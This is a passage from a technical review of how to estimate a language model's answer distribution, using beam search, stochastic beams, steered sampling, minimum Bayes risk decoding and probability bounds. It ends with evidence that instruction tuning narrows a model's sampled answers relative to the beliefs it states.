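In one test, Fadeeva and colleagues replaced the probability weights with equal weights, so that an output with a probability of 0.01 counts as much as one with 0.80. Equal weights estimate the distribution far less accurately. In the example with five distinct answers, they change the estimated disagreement from 0.184 to 0.80, when the true value is 0.20.

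Yet equal weights scored higher than true probabilities in five of twelve comparisons, across three uncertainty measures, two models and two question sets. For the base Llama model on TriviaQA, for example, dissimilarity scored 0.668 with equal weights and 0.623 with true probabilities. The number of different answers that are plausible under a model may help to predict its errors, even when the weights don't match the answers' probabilities.

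The theorem supports beam search as the more accurate estimate of the distribution when the beams cover most of the probability. The experiments instead show that beams often help to detect bad answers, even on questions where they cover too little probability for the theorem to guarantee anything. These results are weak evidence that the beams were closer to the model's beliefs on those questions.

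### Adding samples to a beam

Fadeeva and colleagues also tried combining the two methods, taking some of the ten candidates from a beam and the rest as random samples from outside it. Each beam output keeps its exact probability, and the samples share the remaining probability equally.

Combining the beam with random samples from outside it has a clear advantage over renormalising the beam, because the resulting estimate of the distribution is unbiased. The part in the beam is exact, and the samples give an unbiased estimate of the rest. The random error affects only what is outside the beam, so it is small when the beam covers much of the probability.

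On the bridge question, any sample from outside a beam of five gives 1932 and receives the remaining probability of 0.60. The five beam candidates and this one sample therefore recover the distribution over answers exactly, which a beam of six would not. This example favors the method because everything outside the beam has the same meaning.

The mixture did not reliably improve the detection of bad answers. Fadeeva and colleagues tested it with two base models on subsets of 500 questions from TriviaQA and CoQA. For dissimilarity, the best mixture beat the pure beam by 0.013 to 0.032 in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and lost in the fourth. The winning mixtures had three, four or five beam outputs out of ten. They recommend the plain beam because the best proportion varies so much. That advice suits error detection, but there is good reason to prefer the mixture for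 estimating the model's distribution.

### Sampling without replacement

Another approach is to sample without replacement, which means removing each output once it is drawn and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one before drawing again. Sampling repeatedly and discarding duplicates achieves this, but it is slow if one output has most of the probability. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) shows how to do it in a single pass with a randomised beam search.

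The method relies on a known result. Take each output's log-probability and add an independent random number −ln(−ln u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The k outputs with the highest totals are then a random sample without replacement. Computing a total for every output is impossible, so stochastic beam search assigns the scores from the first token onwards:

1. Give the empty beginning a random score.
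2. Extend each partial output in the beam with every possible token. Draw a random score for each extension, centred on its log-probability in the way just described.
3. Adjust the scores of the extensions so that the highest one equals the score of the partial output they came from.
4. Keep the k extensions with the highest scores, and repeat until all k outputs are complete.

Step 3 prevents the failure in the bridge example, where ordinary beam search lost "1932" as soon as it split into ten wordings. In stochastic beam search, one of those wordings inherits the full score of "1932", so the year keeps its place however many wordings it has. The top-ranked output gives 1932 with probability exactly 0.60. A set of five outputs misses 1932 about once in 1,150 runs, compared with about once in 100 for five ordinary samples.

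The set is not yet an estimate of the distribution, because probable outputs are more likely to be in it. To correct for this, Kool and colleagues divide each output's probability p by an inclusion probability q:

q = 1 − exp(−p e^(−κ))

Here κ is the highest score among the outputs left out of the set, and q is the chance that an output with probability p scores above κ. The estimated probability of a meaning class is the sum of p / q over its members in the set. Kool and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased.

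For a very probable output, q is close to 1, so its weight, p / q, is close to its true probability, as it would be in a beam. For very improbable outputs, q is roughly p e^(−κ), so p / q is roughly e^κ and these outputs all count about equally, as they would among ordinary samples.

Suppose a run on the bridge question returns three wordings of "1932", one wording of "1934" and the empty output, and a sixth output sets κ to −2.08.

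| Answer | Outputs in the set | p | q | p / q | Total | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.157 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1934 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.163 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Empty | 1 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.194 | 0.19 | 23% |

The true figures are 60%, 28% and 12%. Renormalising the probabilities of the same five outputs would give 49%, 19% and 32%, which is much too low for 1932.

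The totals in the table add up to 0.83. Unrescaled totals like these are unbiased but vary a lot from run to run. Rescaling them to sum to 1 adds a small bias, which disappears as the set grows, but in practice makes the estimate much steadier.

Kool and colleagues tested this on three sentences with an English–French translation model. They estimated the average BLEU score of the model's translations and the entropy over strings, 100 times for each set size. At temperatures of 0.05 to 0.2, the rescaled estimates varied much less than those from ordinary samples, with no visible bias. At 0.5 there was little difference. They did not test temperature 1, where the average translation was very poor, so the results do not show a gain for the model's unaltered distribution. Low temperatures concentrate probability on a few outputs. When a question has a short factual answer, probability is often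 concentrated at temperature 1 too, so the method seems most likely to help with such questions.

### Steering samples towards new answers

Different strings can have the same meaning, so sampling without replacement may return ten wordings of one answer. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho (2025) discourage repeated meanings during generation. At each step, a second model scores how closely each possible continuation matches the meaning of each earlier sample. The sampler then lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to its highest score.

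This deliberately distorts the distribution, so each output needs a weight of p / q, where q is its probability under the steered sampler. The weight corrects the distortion by counting outputs more if steering made them less likely and less if it made them more likely. Suppose the first sample on the bridge question gives 1932, and steering lowers the chance of 1932 in the second sample from 0.60 to 0.30. The chances of 1934 and an empty output rise to 0.49 and 0.21. If the second sample still gives 1932, it has a weight of 2, and any other result has a weight of 0.57.

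Park and Cho drew 16 outputs per question and measured how well semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.68 with ordinary samples to 0.77 on CoQA, and from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. These scores again measure how well wrong answers are detected, not how closely the model's distribution is estimated.

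Park and Cho also report the effective sample size, which is roughly how many independent, equally weighted samples would give the same precision. It stayed above 0.4 times the actual number of samples. In the worst case, 16 steered outputs therefore estimated an average about as precisely as six or seven ordinary ones, although they covered more distinct meanings. Steering is also slower, because each output depends on the ones before it and the sampler can't produce them in parallel.

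The weights are correct only if q is the probability with which the sampler produced the output. Fadeeva and colleagues' comparison with temperature sampling does not meet this requirement. Temperature acts on each token separately, but they weight each output by p^(1 − 1/T), which would be right if temperature sharpened the distribution over complete outputs.

On the bridge question at temperature 0.5, 1932 makes up 80% of unweighted samples on average, although the model gives it a probability of 60%. With many samples, the weights p^(1 − 1/T) would move the estimate to 83%, even further from 60%. Getting 60% requires computing q by multiplying the altered token probabilities. The weights may therefore partly explain the poor results for temperature sampling in that comparison.

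### What a candidate set can prove

Everything so far has been an estimate, but exact output probabilities also give firm bounds. A meaning class has at least as much probability as its members in the candidate set. It has at most that amount plus all the probability outside the set:

(class's mass in the set) ≤ p(c | x) ≤ (class's mass in the set) + (1 − covered mass)

This requires the original probabilities. Dividing them by the beam's total probability, as one does to treat the beam as a distribution, hides how much probability is missing. Kool and colleagues make the same distinction for average translation quality. The sum over a beam with the original probabilities is a lower bound, while the rescaled sum is only a heuristic estimate.

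On the bridge question, a beam of five proves only this:

| Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound | True probability | Renormalised beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1934 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Empty | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The renormalised beam makes 1934 look like clearly the most probable answer, but the bounds from the same five outputs allow 1932 to be more than twice as probable. Proving that 1932 leads takes a beam of thirteen, which puts 1932 at 0.48 or more and 1934 at 0.40 or less.

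Each interval is as wide as the probability outside the set, so the more probability a beam covers, the narrower the intervals. In the example with five distinct answers, the top answer's probability must lie between 0.80 and 0.82. In the question about the *Santa Clause* films, the ten beam outputs cover only 0.396. "Tim Allen" accounts for 0.330 of that and other answers for 0.066, so the model's probability for Tim Allen is between 0.33 and 0.93. Renormalising gives a single estimate of 0.83, which doesn't show how wide that range is.

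The bounds work for any set of distinct outputs with known probabilities, including random samples with duplicates removed. They also complement the corrections for unseen answers described earlier. Those corrections estimate how much probability the samples missed. With token probabilities, one can calculate the total probability of the missing strings exactly, but not how much of it belongs to new answers rather than new wordings of answers already seen.

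*BEAVER* (2025) uses the same principle to bound the probability that a model's output meets a given condition. It builds a tree of partial and complete outputs and tracks the probability of each. The lower bound is the total probability of the complete outputs that meet the condition. The upper bound adds the probability of the partial outputs that are still unresolved. Extending the tree narrows the gap between the two bounds.

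Keeping the partial outputs can help even more if they already determine the answer. After one step on the bridge question, the three possible beginnings have probabilities of 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. If nothing that follows can change the year, these are the whole distribution over answers, and a tester doesn't need to enumerate the wordings. But an output that begins "1932" could continue "is the usual date, but it opened in 1934", so the tester has to rule out such continuations before assigning all of that beginning's probability to 1932.

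## What do candidate sets chosen by minimum Bayes risk keep, and what do they lose?

Beam search and sampling each produce a set of outputs, but a user usually wants a single answer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares each candidate with outputs drawn from the model and returns the one that agrees with them best on average. The outputs it favours usually don't represent the model's distribution well, even though the choice draws on the whole distribution. The outputs used for the comparison can still be representative.

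### Expected utility

The rule comes from decision theory. Let u(y, h) measure how good it is to answer h when the right output is y. The decoder doesn't know the right output, so it averages over the model's own probabilities:

U(h) = Σ p(y | x) u(y, h), over all outputs y

MBR returns the candidate h with the highest expected utility, U(h). If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the Bayes risk of h is 1 − U(h), so maximising expected utility minimises the risk.

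Suppose u is 1 when y and h are the same string and 0 otherwise. Then only the y = h term remains in the sum, so U(h) equals p(h | x) and MBR returns the mode. Eikema and Aziz therefore describe the search for the mode as MBR with a very strict utility, which gives no credit to a translation that differs from the right one by a comma.

Nobody can sum over all outputs or search through all of them, so in practice the decoder works with two finite sets:

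1. Draw outputs from the model. These form the evidence set, and duplicates stay in it because their frequency represents probability.
2. Collect the outputs to choose from. These form the hypothesis set.
3. For each hypothesis, average its utility against every output in the evidence set.
4. Return the hypothesis with the highest average.

Many implementations use the same outputs as both evidence and hypotheses, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, recommend separate sets, with evidence that represents the distribution broadly and hypotheses that come only from its high-quality region. They summarised news articles with 30 ancestral samples as evidence and 30 samples at temperature 0.5 as hypotheses. On a measure of word overlap with human summaries, MBR scored 46.3 and beam search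 with a beam of five scored 43.2. Earlier researchers had found MBR worse than beam search with the same model, data and utility. Bertsch and colleagues think the choice of hypotheses explains the difference, because the earlier work had reused the evidence set as hypotheses and added outputs from other decoders.

### MBR on the bridge question

For the bridge question, let the utility be 1 if two outputs have the same meaning and 0 otherwise.

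| Hypothesis | Same-string utility | Same-meaning utility | Same-meaning utility, beam of five as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any "1932" wording | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Any "1934" wording | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Empty output | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

MBR picks 1932 when its evidence is the full distribution or enough ancestral samples. Each wording of "1932" gets credit for the probability of the other wordings, which corrects for the split in probability that caused beam search's error.

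But all ten "1932" wordings tie at 0.60, so the top five candidates all give that year. Treating this list as a sample of the model's answers would give a semantic entropy of zero, when the true value is 0.92 nats. A list of ten would give the same result because the first "1934" wording ranks eleventh.

The last column uses the beam of five as evidence, weighted by probability. MBR now picks 1934. Even a hypothesis set containing every output the model can produce would not correct this, because the evidence contains no support for 1932.

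The evidence set therefore reflects the model's belief, but the selected list does not. The scores preserve part of it, since the 0.60 next to a "1932" wording is the model's belief in that year. That number doesn't show whether the other 0.40 belongs to one rival answer or twenty. A tester who wants a short list can keep one hypothesis per meaning class, with its score. For the bridge, this gives 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, the exact distribution over answers. This method works only with an all-or-nothing utility, because graded similarity scores don't add up to one.

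### What MBR filters out of translations

Eikema and Aziz tested MBR on the translation models described earlier. They used 30 ancestral samples as both evidence and hypotheses, with METEOR as the utility. The table shows average METEOR scores on the test sets. For the last column, they used the human reference to pick the best of the 30 samples.

| Languages, to and from English | Beam search | Single sample | MBR | Best of the samples |
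|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

MBR closed most of the gap between a single sample and beam search for German, and beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala. The average win came only from translating out of English, where MBR was clearly ahead for both Nepali (34.9 against 31.3) and Sinhala (34.8 against 30.3). It lost slightly when translating into English. The comparison also favours MBR, which was maximising the same metric used to judge it.

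These translation distributions are so flat that a thousand samples may all differ, in which case frequency can't separate an empty output from a good translation. Similarity can separate them, because a good translation shares words with many samples, while an empty output resembles none of the others and so has very low expected utility.

MBR also produces fewer copies of the source sentence. When Müller and Sennrich made a tenth of the training examples copies, about half of the outputs from beam search were copies, compared with less than 10% of those from MBR. For Arabic to German, MBR scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when copies made up 5% to 25% of the training data. It also produced fewer hallucinations, which they defined as translations with almost no overlap with the reference. On ordinary test data from the training domain, MBR came close to beam search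 but did not beat it.

This filtering makes MBR safer for translation but makes its outputs less representative of the model's distribution. A model that has learned to copy a tenth of the time gives copies about a tenth of its probability, and someone who sees only MBR outputs would underestimate that share.

The utility also introduces distortions. In Müller and Sennrich's German–French system, human translations averaged 20.2 tokens and ancestral samples 20.0. MBR with chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters, produced outputs averaging 18.0 tokens when chrF mainly penalised unmatched additions and 20.9 when it mainly penalised omissions. MBR also overused common words, though less than beam search did. A rare word appears in few samples, so a hypothesis gains little overlap with them by including it.

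### Which outputs should be the evidence?

If the expected utility is an average over the model's distribution, ancestral samples are the natural way to estimate it. But many translation researchers define it as an average over the translations that competent people would write, and use the model's outputs as a substitute. Under that definition, it makes sense to discard outputs that the model can produce but a competent person wouldn't write.

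Epsilon sampling removes every token whose probability is below a threshold ε and rescales the rest. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) illustrates the reason with one step of an English–German translation. All but five tokens have a probability below 0.02, but together they hold 21.4% of the probability, so ancestral sampling would choose one of them about once in five draws.

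They ran MBR with 1,024 samples per sentence and BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, as the utility. Professional translators then marked the errors. Lower scores are better:

| Method | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR, epsilon sampling | 1.04 | 3.61 | 1.07 | 3.02 |
| MBR, ancestral sampling | 1.16 | 4.12 | 1.40 | 3.49 |
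| MBR, epsilon sampling at temperature 2 | 1.26 | 4.40 | 1.25 | 3.38 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 1.36 | 4.77 | 1.43 | 3.61 |

Epsilon sampling at ε = 0.02 gave the best MBR translations in every direction. It usually got higher BLEURT scores at temperature 2, but the translators preferred its translations at temperature 1. The larger search had found translations whose BLEURT scores were too high. But Freitag and colleagues used the same samples as evidence and hypotheses, so the experiment can't show whether epsilon sampling supplied better evidence or just better translations to choose from.

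In *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024) kept the hypotheses fixed, at 100 epsilon samples per sentence, and varied only the evidence. They tested translation between English and either German or Russian, using COMET, another neural metric, as both the utility and the final score. Evidence from top-p sampling at 0.9 gave the highest scores in all four directions, and evidence from a beam of 100 gave the lowest. Epsilon sampling scored about the same as ancestral sampling in two directions and slightly higher in the other two.

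Top-p evidence beat ancestral evidence by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, with scores between 80 and 90. Even MBR with beam evidence beat ordinary beam search by 0.9 to 2.1 points. Most of Freitag and colleagues' improvement could therefore have come from better hypotheses, although the two experiments used different models and metrics.

Ohashi and colleagues then asked why some evidence sets work better than others. They represented each text by its utility scores against all the hypotheses, and measured how far the human translation lay from its nearest neighbours in the evidence set. A small distance, or low anomaly score, means the human translation would not stand out among the samples.

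With 25 neighbours, the anomaly score's rank correlation with translation quality was 0.89 to 0.94, in the expected direction. The samples' covered mass correlated at only 0.06 to 0.35, and in the wrong direction. When the researchers averaged over all 100 samples instead of the nearest ones, the anomaly score's correlation fell to between 0.03 and 0.37. Good evidence apparently has to include some outputs close to what a person would write, but can also include many that aren't. The result is only suggestive, and the exact values mean little, because each correlation compares just six sampling runs, two of which differ only in their random seed, and the researchers tried eleven versions of the anomaly score.

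Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, give a reason to want varied evidence. MBR averages the scores that the evidence outputs give a hypothesis. The squared error of this average, compared with a human rating, equals the average squared error of the individual scores minus their variance. If a person would rate a translation 0.6 and two evidence outputs score it 0.4 and 0.8, the errors cancel, whereas if both score it 0.4, the average is 0.2 too low. Variety helps only if the individual scores don't get worse, and Kamigaito and colleagues show that increasing either the variance or the average individual error generally affects the other.

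All of this work judges evidence by human translations or human ratings. Ancestral samples remain the right evidence for a different aim, finding out what the model believes. Epsilon sampling, like top-k and top-p, can remove answers entirely, and ten steps like the English–German one above would remove 91% of the probability. A belief estimate should include the weight a model gives to answers that no competent person would write, because that weight is a fact about the model.

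### Which differences the utility counts

The same-meaning utility treats all wordings of a year as the same answer and different years as entirely different answers. Other utilities can treat different years as similar. Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier research in which MBR with COMET produced more mistakes in names and numbers because the metric was not sensitive enough to them. Suppose a utility gives 0.9 when two sentences about the bridge differ only in the year. The expected utility of a "1932" wording rises from 0.60 to 0.85, and that of a "1934" wording from 0.28 to 0.82. The model's probabilities haven't changed, but the scores now reflect almost none of its uncertainty about the year.

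Self-consistency, a common method for models that reason before answering, samples several reasoning traces, extracts the answer from each, and returns the most frequent one. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR with a utility of 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise. The vote shares estimate the distribution over answers after summing over traces, which the first section identified as the relevant one. Only samples have frequencies that reflect probability, which explains why the original self-consistency experiments got better results from them than from beams. Returning only the winning answer discards the estimate, so a user can't tell a vote of 40 to 0 from one of 14 to 13 to 13.

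With a graded utility, MBR can choose an answer that the model would never give. Suppose a tester adds "in the early 1930s" to the hypotheses for the bridge question, and the utility scores it 0.8 against either year. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70, so it beats 1932. This is a sensible cautious reply, but the model gave it no probability.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) constructs such answers deliberately. The method converts each sampled reply into a simpler object, such as a number or a set of answers, and calculates the best object directly, whether or not the model ever produced it. For sets, if each wrongly included or omitted item counts as one error, the best reply contains every item with a probability of at least one half. If a model replies {A, B}, {A, C} or {B, C} with equal probability, each item has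 a probability of two thirds, so the best reply is {A, B, C}. It has one error against each of the model's replies, while {A, B} has 1.33 on average. The paper reports that these constructed answers were better than those from beam search and self-consistency on question answering, summarisation and translation. The constructed answers summarise the model's distribution under a stated loss function, so it would be wrong to quote them as examples of what the model says.

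### Expected risk as a measure of uncertainty

The risk of the chosen answer also measures the model's uncertainty. With a same-meaning utility, this risk is one minus the probability of the largest meaning class, or 0.40 for the bridge. Tomov and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable risk can't exceed the risk of the true answer, so the model puts at least 0.40 of its probability on wrong answers, whatever year the bridge opened. A low risk doesn't guarantee that the true answer has a high probability, because the model may put most of its probability on a wrong one.

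Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine this risk with the probability of the exact string. Their uncertainty score multiplies the two parts:

CoCoA(h) = −ln p(h | x) × average disagreement between h and the samples

On the bridge question, the scores would be as follows:

| Candidate | −ln p | Average disagreement | CoCoA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "1932" wording | 2.81 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
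| A "1934" wording | 2.66 | 0.72 | 1.91 |
| Empty output | 2.12 | 0.88 | 1.87 |

The score correctly rates 1932 as the least uncertain. But it rates a "1934" wording as slightly more uncertain than the empty output, although the model gives 1934 more than twice the probability of the empty output. The first factor makes the score depend on the number of wordings again. If "1932" had twenty equally likely wordings instead of ten, its score would rise to 1.40 with no change in the model's belief about the year.

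CoCoA is nevertheless good at finding poor outputs. Vashurin and colleagues used the same kind of score as in the comparison of beams and samples, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but allowed the test to discard at most half the answers. These are the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measure | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability alone | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
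| Disagreement alone | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| CoCoA | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |

The combination helped most in translation and only a little in question answering. Disagreement alone, the measure that corresponds most closely to belief, was nearly useless for summaries. The probability of a single string can evidently help to predict quality even when it reveals little about how the model divides its belief among answers. The method needs repeated samples, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this may take too much computation when users need a quick reply. Vashurin and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the disagreement from the model's internal activations, which gave similar results without the extra samples.

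The choice of evidence matters more for measuring uncertainty than for choosing an output. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) used expected utility to decide when a German–English translation system should abstain. This worked with ancestral samples, even for a single model, but failed completely when a single model used beams. Yet beams gave the single model better translations, at 35.9 BLEU against 33.7 for samples with the same number of comparisons. A developer who picked the decoder by translation quality would therefore have chosen beams, which were useless for deciding when to abstain.

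Daheim and colleagues mainly propose pooling evidence from several models, or from several plausible versions of one model's weights. In one test with prompted language models, a single model averaged 24.6 BLEU and three pooled models reached 29.1, although the pooled set was also three times as large. Pooled evidence represents a mixture of models, so its spread includes their disagreements and doesn't measure the uncertainty of any one of them.

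Some tasks need to show a range of alternatives as well as a chosen output. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, study automatic feedback on research papers, where human reviewers often disagree about the score. Their system picks the written review with the highest expected utility over the possible scores. It also reports a set of plausible scores, because the most probable score alone would not show the uncertainty. The set includes every score whose probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers tune on separate examples so that the set contains the right score at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If several scores are legitimate for the same paper, the rate they can guarantee drops to 80%, though the rate in practice is often close to 90%.

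The threshold comes from human labels, so the set shows which scores reviewers could plausibly give and doesn't directly measure what the model believes. The two can differ widely. When Daheim and Gurevych asked Qwen3-14B for a review score without giving it examples, the model put nearly all its probability on one score.

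## Do a model's sampled answers match the beliefs it states and acts on?

When Qwen3-14B put nearly all its probability on one review score, it may have been certain of that score, or it may have been giving its best guess every time. Its output distribution would look the same either way. Earlier sections defined a model's belief in an answer as the total probability of all the ways of giving it. Even a perfect estimate of that total would not show whether it should be called a belief.

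### Three distributions for one coin

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, argue that people want three different distributions from language models and often mistake one for another. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose that it lands heads 60% of the time, and that people who write about coin tosses mention heads more often than that, in 75% of cases. (Both figures are invented.)

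| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | How people's writing continues | 0.75 |
| Response | The best single answer | 1 |
| Event | How likely the outcome is | 0.60 |

A model guessing the next toss should always answer "heads", which is right 60% of the time. If it answered "heads" in 60% of samples and "tails" in 40%, it would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. It should answer 0.6 only when asked how likely heads is. So a model that answers "heads" in every sample may still believe that heads has a probability of 0.6.

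The wording of a prompt alone can make a model's sampled answers differ from its beliefs. Wagner and Abend consider who might have written the text that a model continues. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A writer who saw the toss and always reports the result would write "heads" 60% of the time, while a writer who knows the coin's bias and has to guess would write it every time. A question calls for a guess, so a model that had learned its training data perfectly could still give the same answer in every sample.

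Samples can also vary when there is little doubt about the answer. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers a question about the Earth's shape at the rates found in a US survey: 80% round, 10% flat and 10% "I'm not sure". It would call the Earth flat in one sample out of ten, but that share would reflect what people say rather than the strength of the evidence.

Wagner and Abend conclude that generation probabilities are not confidence scores, and that asking the model for an explicit probability is the only common method that targets the event distribution. Their argument holds for a model that always gives its best answer, but samples from such a model would never disagree. Real models' samples do, and in the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment described earlier, that disagreement helped identify wrong answers. Real models' samples reflect some of their uncertainty, but not all of it.

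### How training narrows the spread

Developers turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies. In later stages it earns rewards for replies that people prefer or that a program can check. Reward alone would be highest if the model put all its probability on the best reply, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training has a standard form:

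new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a group apart. Its first answer is right for 60% of them and its second for 40%, and it gives the two answers at those rates. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. If λ is 0.05, training raises the first answer's share from 60% to 99%, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions. For a group that splits 52% to 48%, the same training raises the first answer's share only to 71%.

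The group with the closer split still has more varied samples, so variation still shows where the model is less certain. But an answer's share of the samples no longer shows how likely it is to be right. This would explain how the spread of samples can help detect errors even though it greatly exaggerates the model's belief in its favourite answer.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw from five stated distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 choice between two letters. They compared 200 draws with each target using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes.

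| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that gave one of the most probable options on every call would score 0.54 on these five targets, so the instruction-tuned Qwen model had collapsed about as far as it could. The one exception to the pattern was Llama on the 70/30 choice, where the distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after instruction tuning.

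OLMo 2's developers released a checkpoint from every training stage. The distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Each stage builds on the last, so we can't tell from these figures what any stage would do alone. Mistral's developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the narrowing doesn't require preference training. Further training on ordinary text and code did not cause it, since a Qwen model trained on trillions of additional tokens of that kind scored 0.17.

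Jang and colleagues also added the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base model in varying amounts. For Qwen, the distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that the tuning itself narrows the distribution, at least in models of seven or eight billion parameters. Jang and colleagues had no matched pairs of larger models.

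### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

In another experiment, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it chose only B. Across five such tasks, the distance between its choices and the target probabilities averaged 0.52 with a plain request and 0.43 with the best of seven alternative prompts. When they asked the model to describe the distribution instead, the distance was 0.03.

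The argument that a good guesser repeats its best answer doesn't apply here, because someone who asks for a random draw wants the answers to vary. But a grader who sees one reply at a time would accept either letter, so rewarding single replies doesn't train a model to vary its answers. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) found the same combination in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. On ten prompts about events such as rolling a die, every reply was a possible outcome, but the token probabilities consistently differed from the theoretical ones.

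The distance of 0.03 is weak evidence about belief, since the prompt contained the distribution and the model could copy it. A test on opinion surveys avoids this problem. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. For each question, they collected one answer for each of 100 invented respondents. The distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46. Asking once for the population's distribution of answers, without describing any respondents, reduced the distance to 0.22. When they repeated the same question 50 times for the same invented respondent, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the question-respondent pairs they tried.

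The gap is even wider in a pilot test from Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B which of 300 US airports a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly to. In one version, they asked the model 300 times to name one airport. In the other, they asked it to give probabilities for the airports and averaged about 20 replies.

| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1.0 |
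|---|---|---|
| Airports named in 300 single choices | 1 | 2 |
| Airports in the stated distributions | 35 | 34 |
| Entropy of the single choices, in bits | 0 | 0.18 |
| Entropy of the stated distributions, in bits | 3.97 | 4.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. On the scale used here, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At temperature 0.2, the model chose Chicago O'Hare every time. The divergence of 0.64 implies that its stated distribution gave O'Hare only about 18%. At temperature 1.0 the model still chose O'Hare 97% of the time, so the low temperature was not the cause of its near-uniform choices.

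Someone who took the 300 choices as the model's belief would conclude that travellers from Indianapolis almost always fly to Chicago. The stated distribution is more plausible, but Huang and colleagues had no real travel data to check it against. Stated distributions also depended heavily on the model. Pairs of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most probable airport for only 5% to 30% of traveller profiles, depending on the pair.

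Models also don't always do better when they answer explicitly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could nearly always name the type and parameters of a distribution in its prompt. When they asked it to write out the probabilities of the outcomes, its lists were as wrong as its draws, with a typical distance of 0.71 from the target.

A model's first answer can also conflict with its later calculations. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital workers. On a multiple-choice question about one worker's chance of having anxiety, the model put 99.96% of its probability on the right answer, 11%. In an open dialogue with the same statistics, it first picked anxiety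 as the condition with the highest rate, then calculated 14.6% for burnout and 10.5% for anxiety. A candidate set made of its opening words would have recorded the choice of anxiety, which the model's own arithmetic contradicted a few lines later.

### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi and colleagues tried to close the gap by training. They started from a common form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of replies to each prompt and rewards each reply relative to the group's average. Using a score for how well the whole group matches the target as the reward gives the model nothing to learn from, because every reply gets the same score and none is better than average.

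Their solution scores each reply by how rare its outcome is among the other replies:

A = 2 × (target probability of the outcome − its share among the other replies)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 64 replies contains 60 As and 4 Bs. Each A scores −0.47 and each B scores +0.50 before the method subtracts the group average. Training then makes B more likely until the shares are close to the target.

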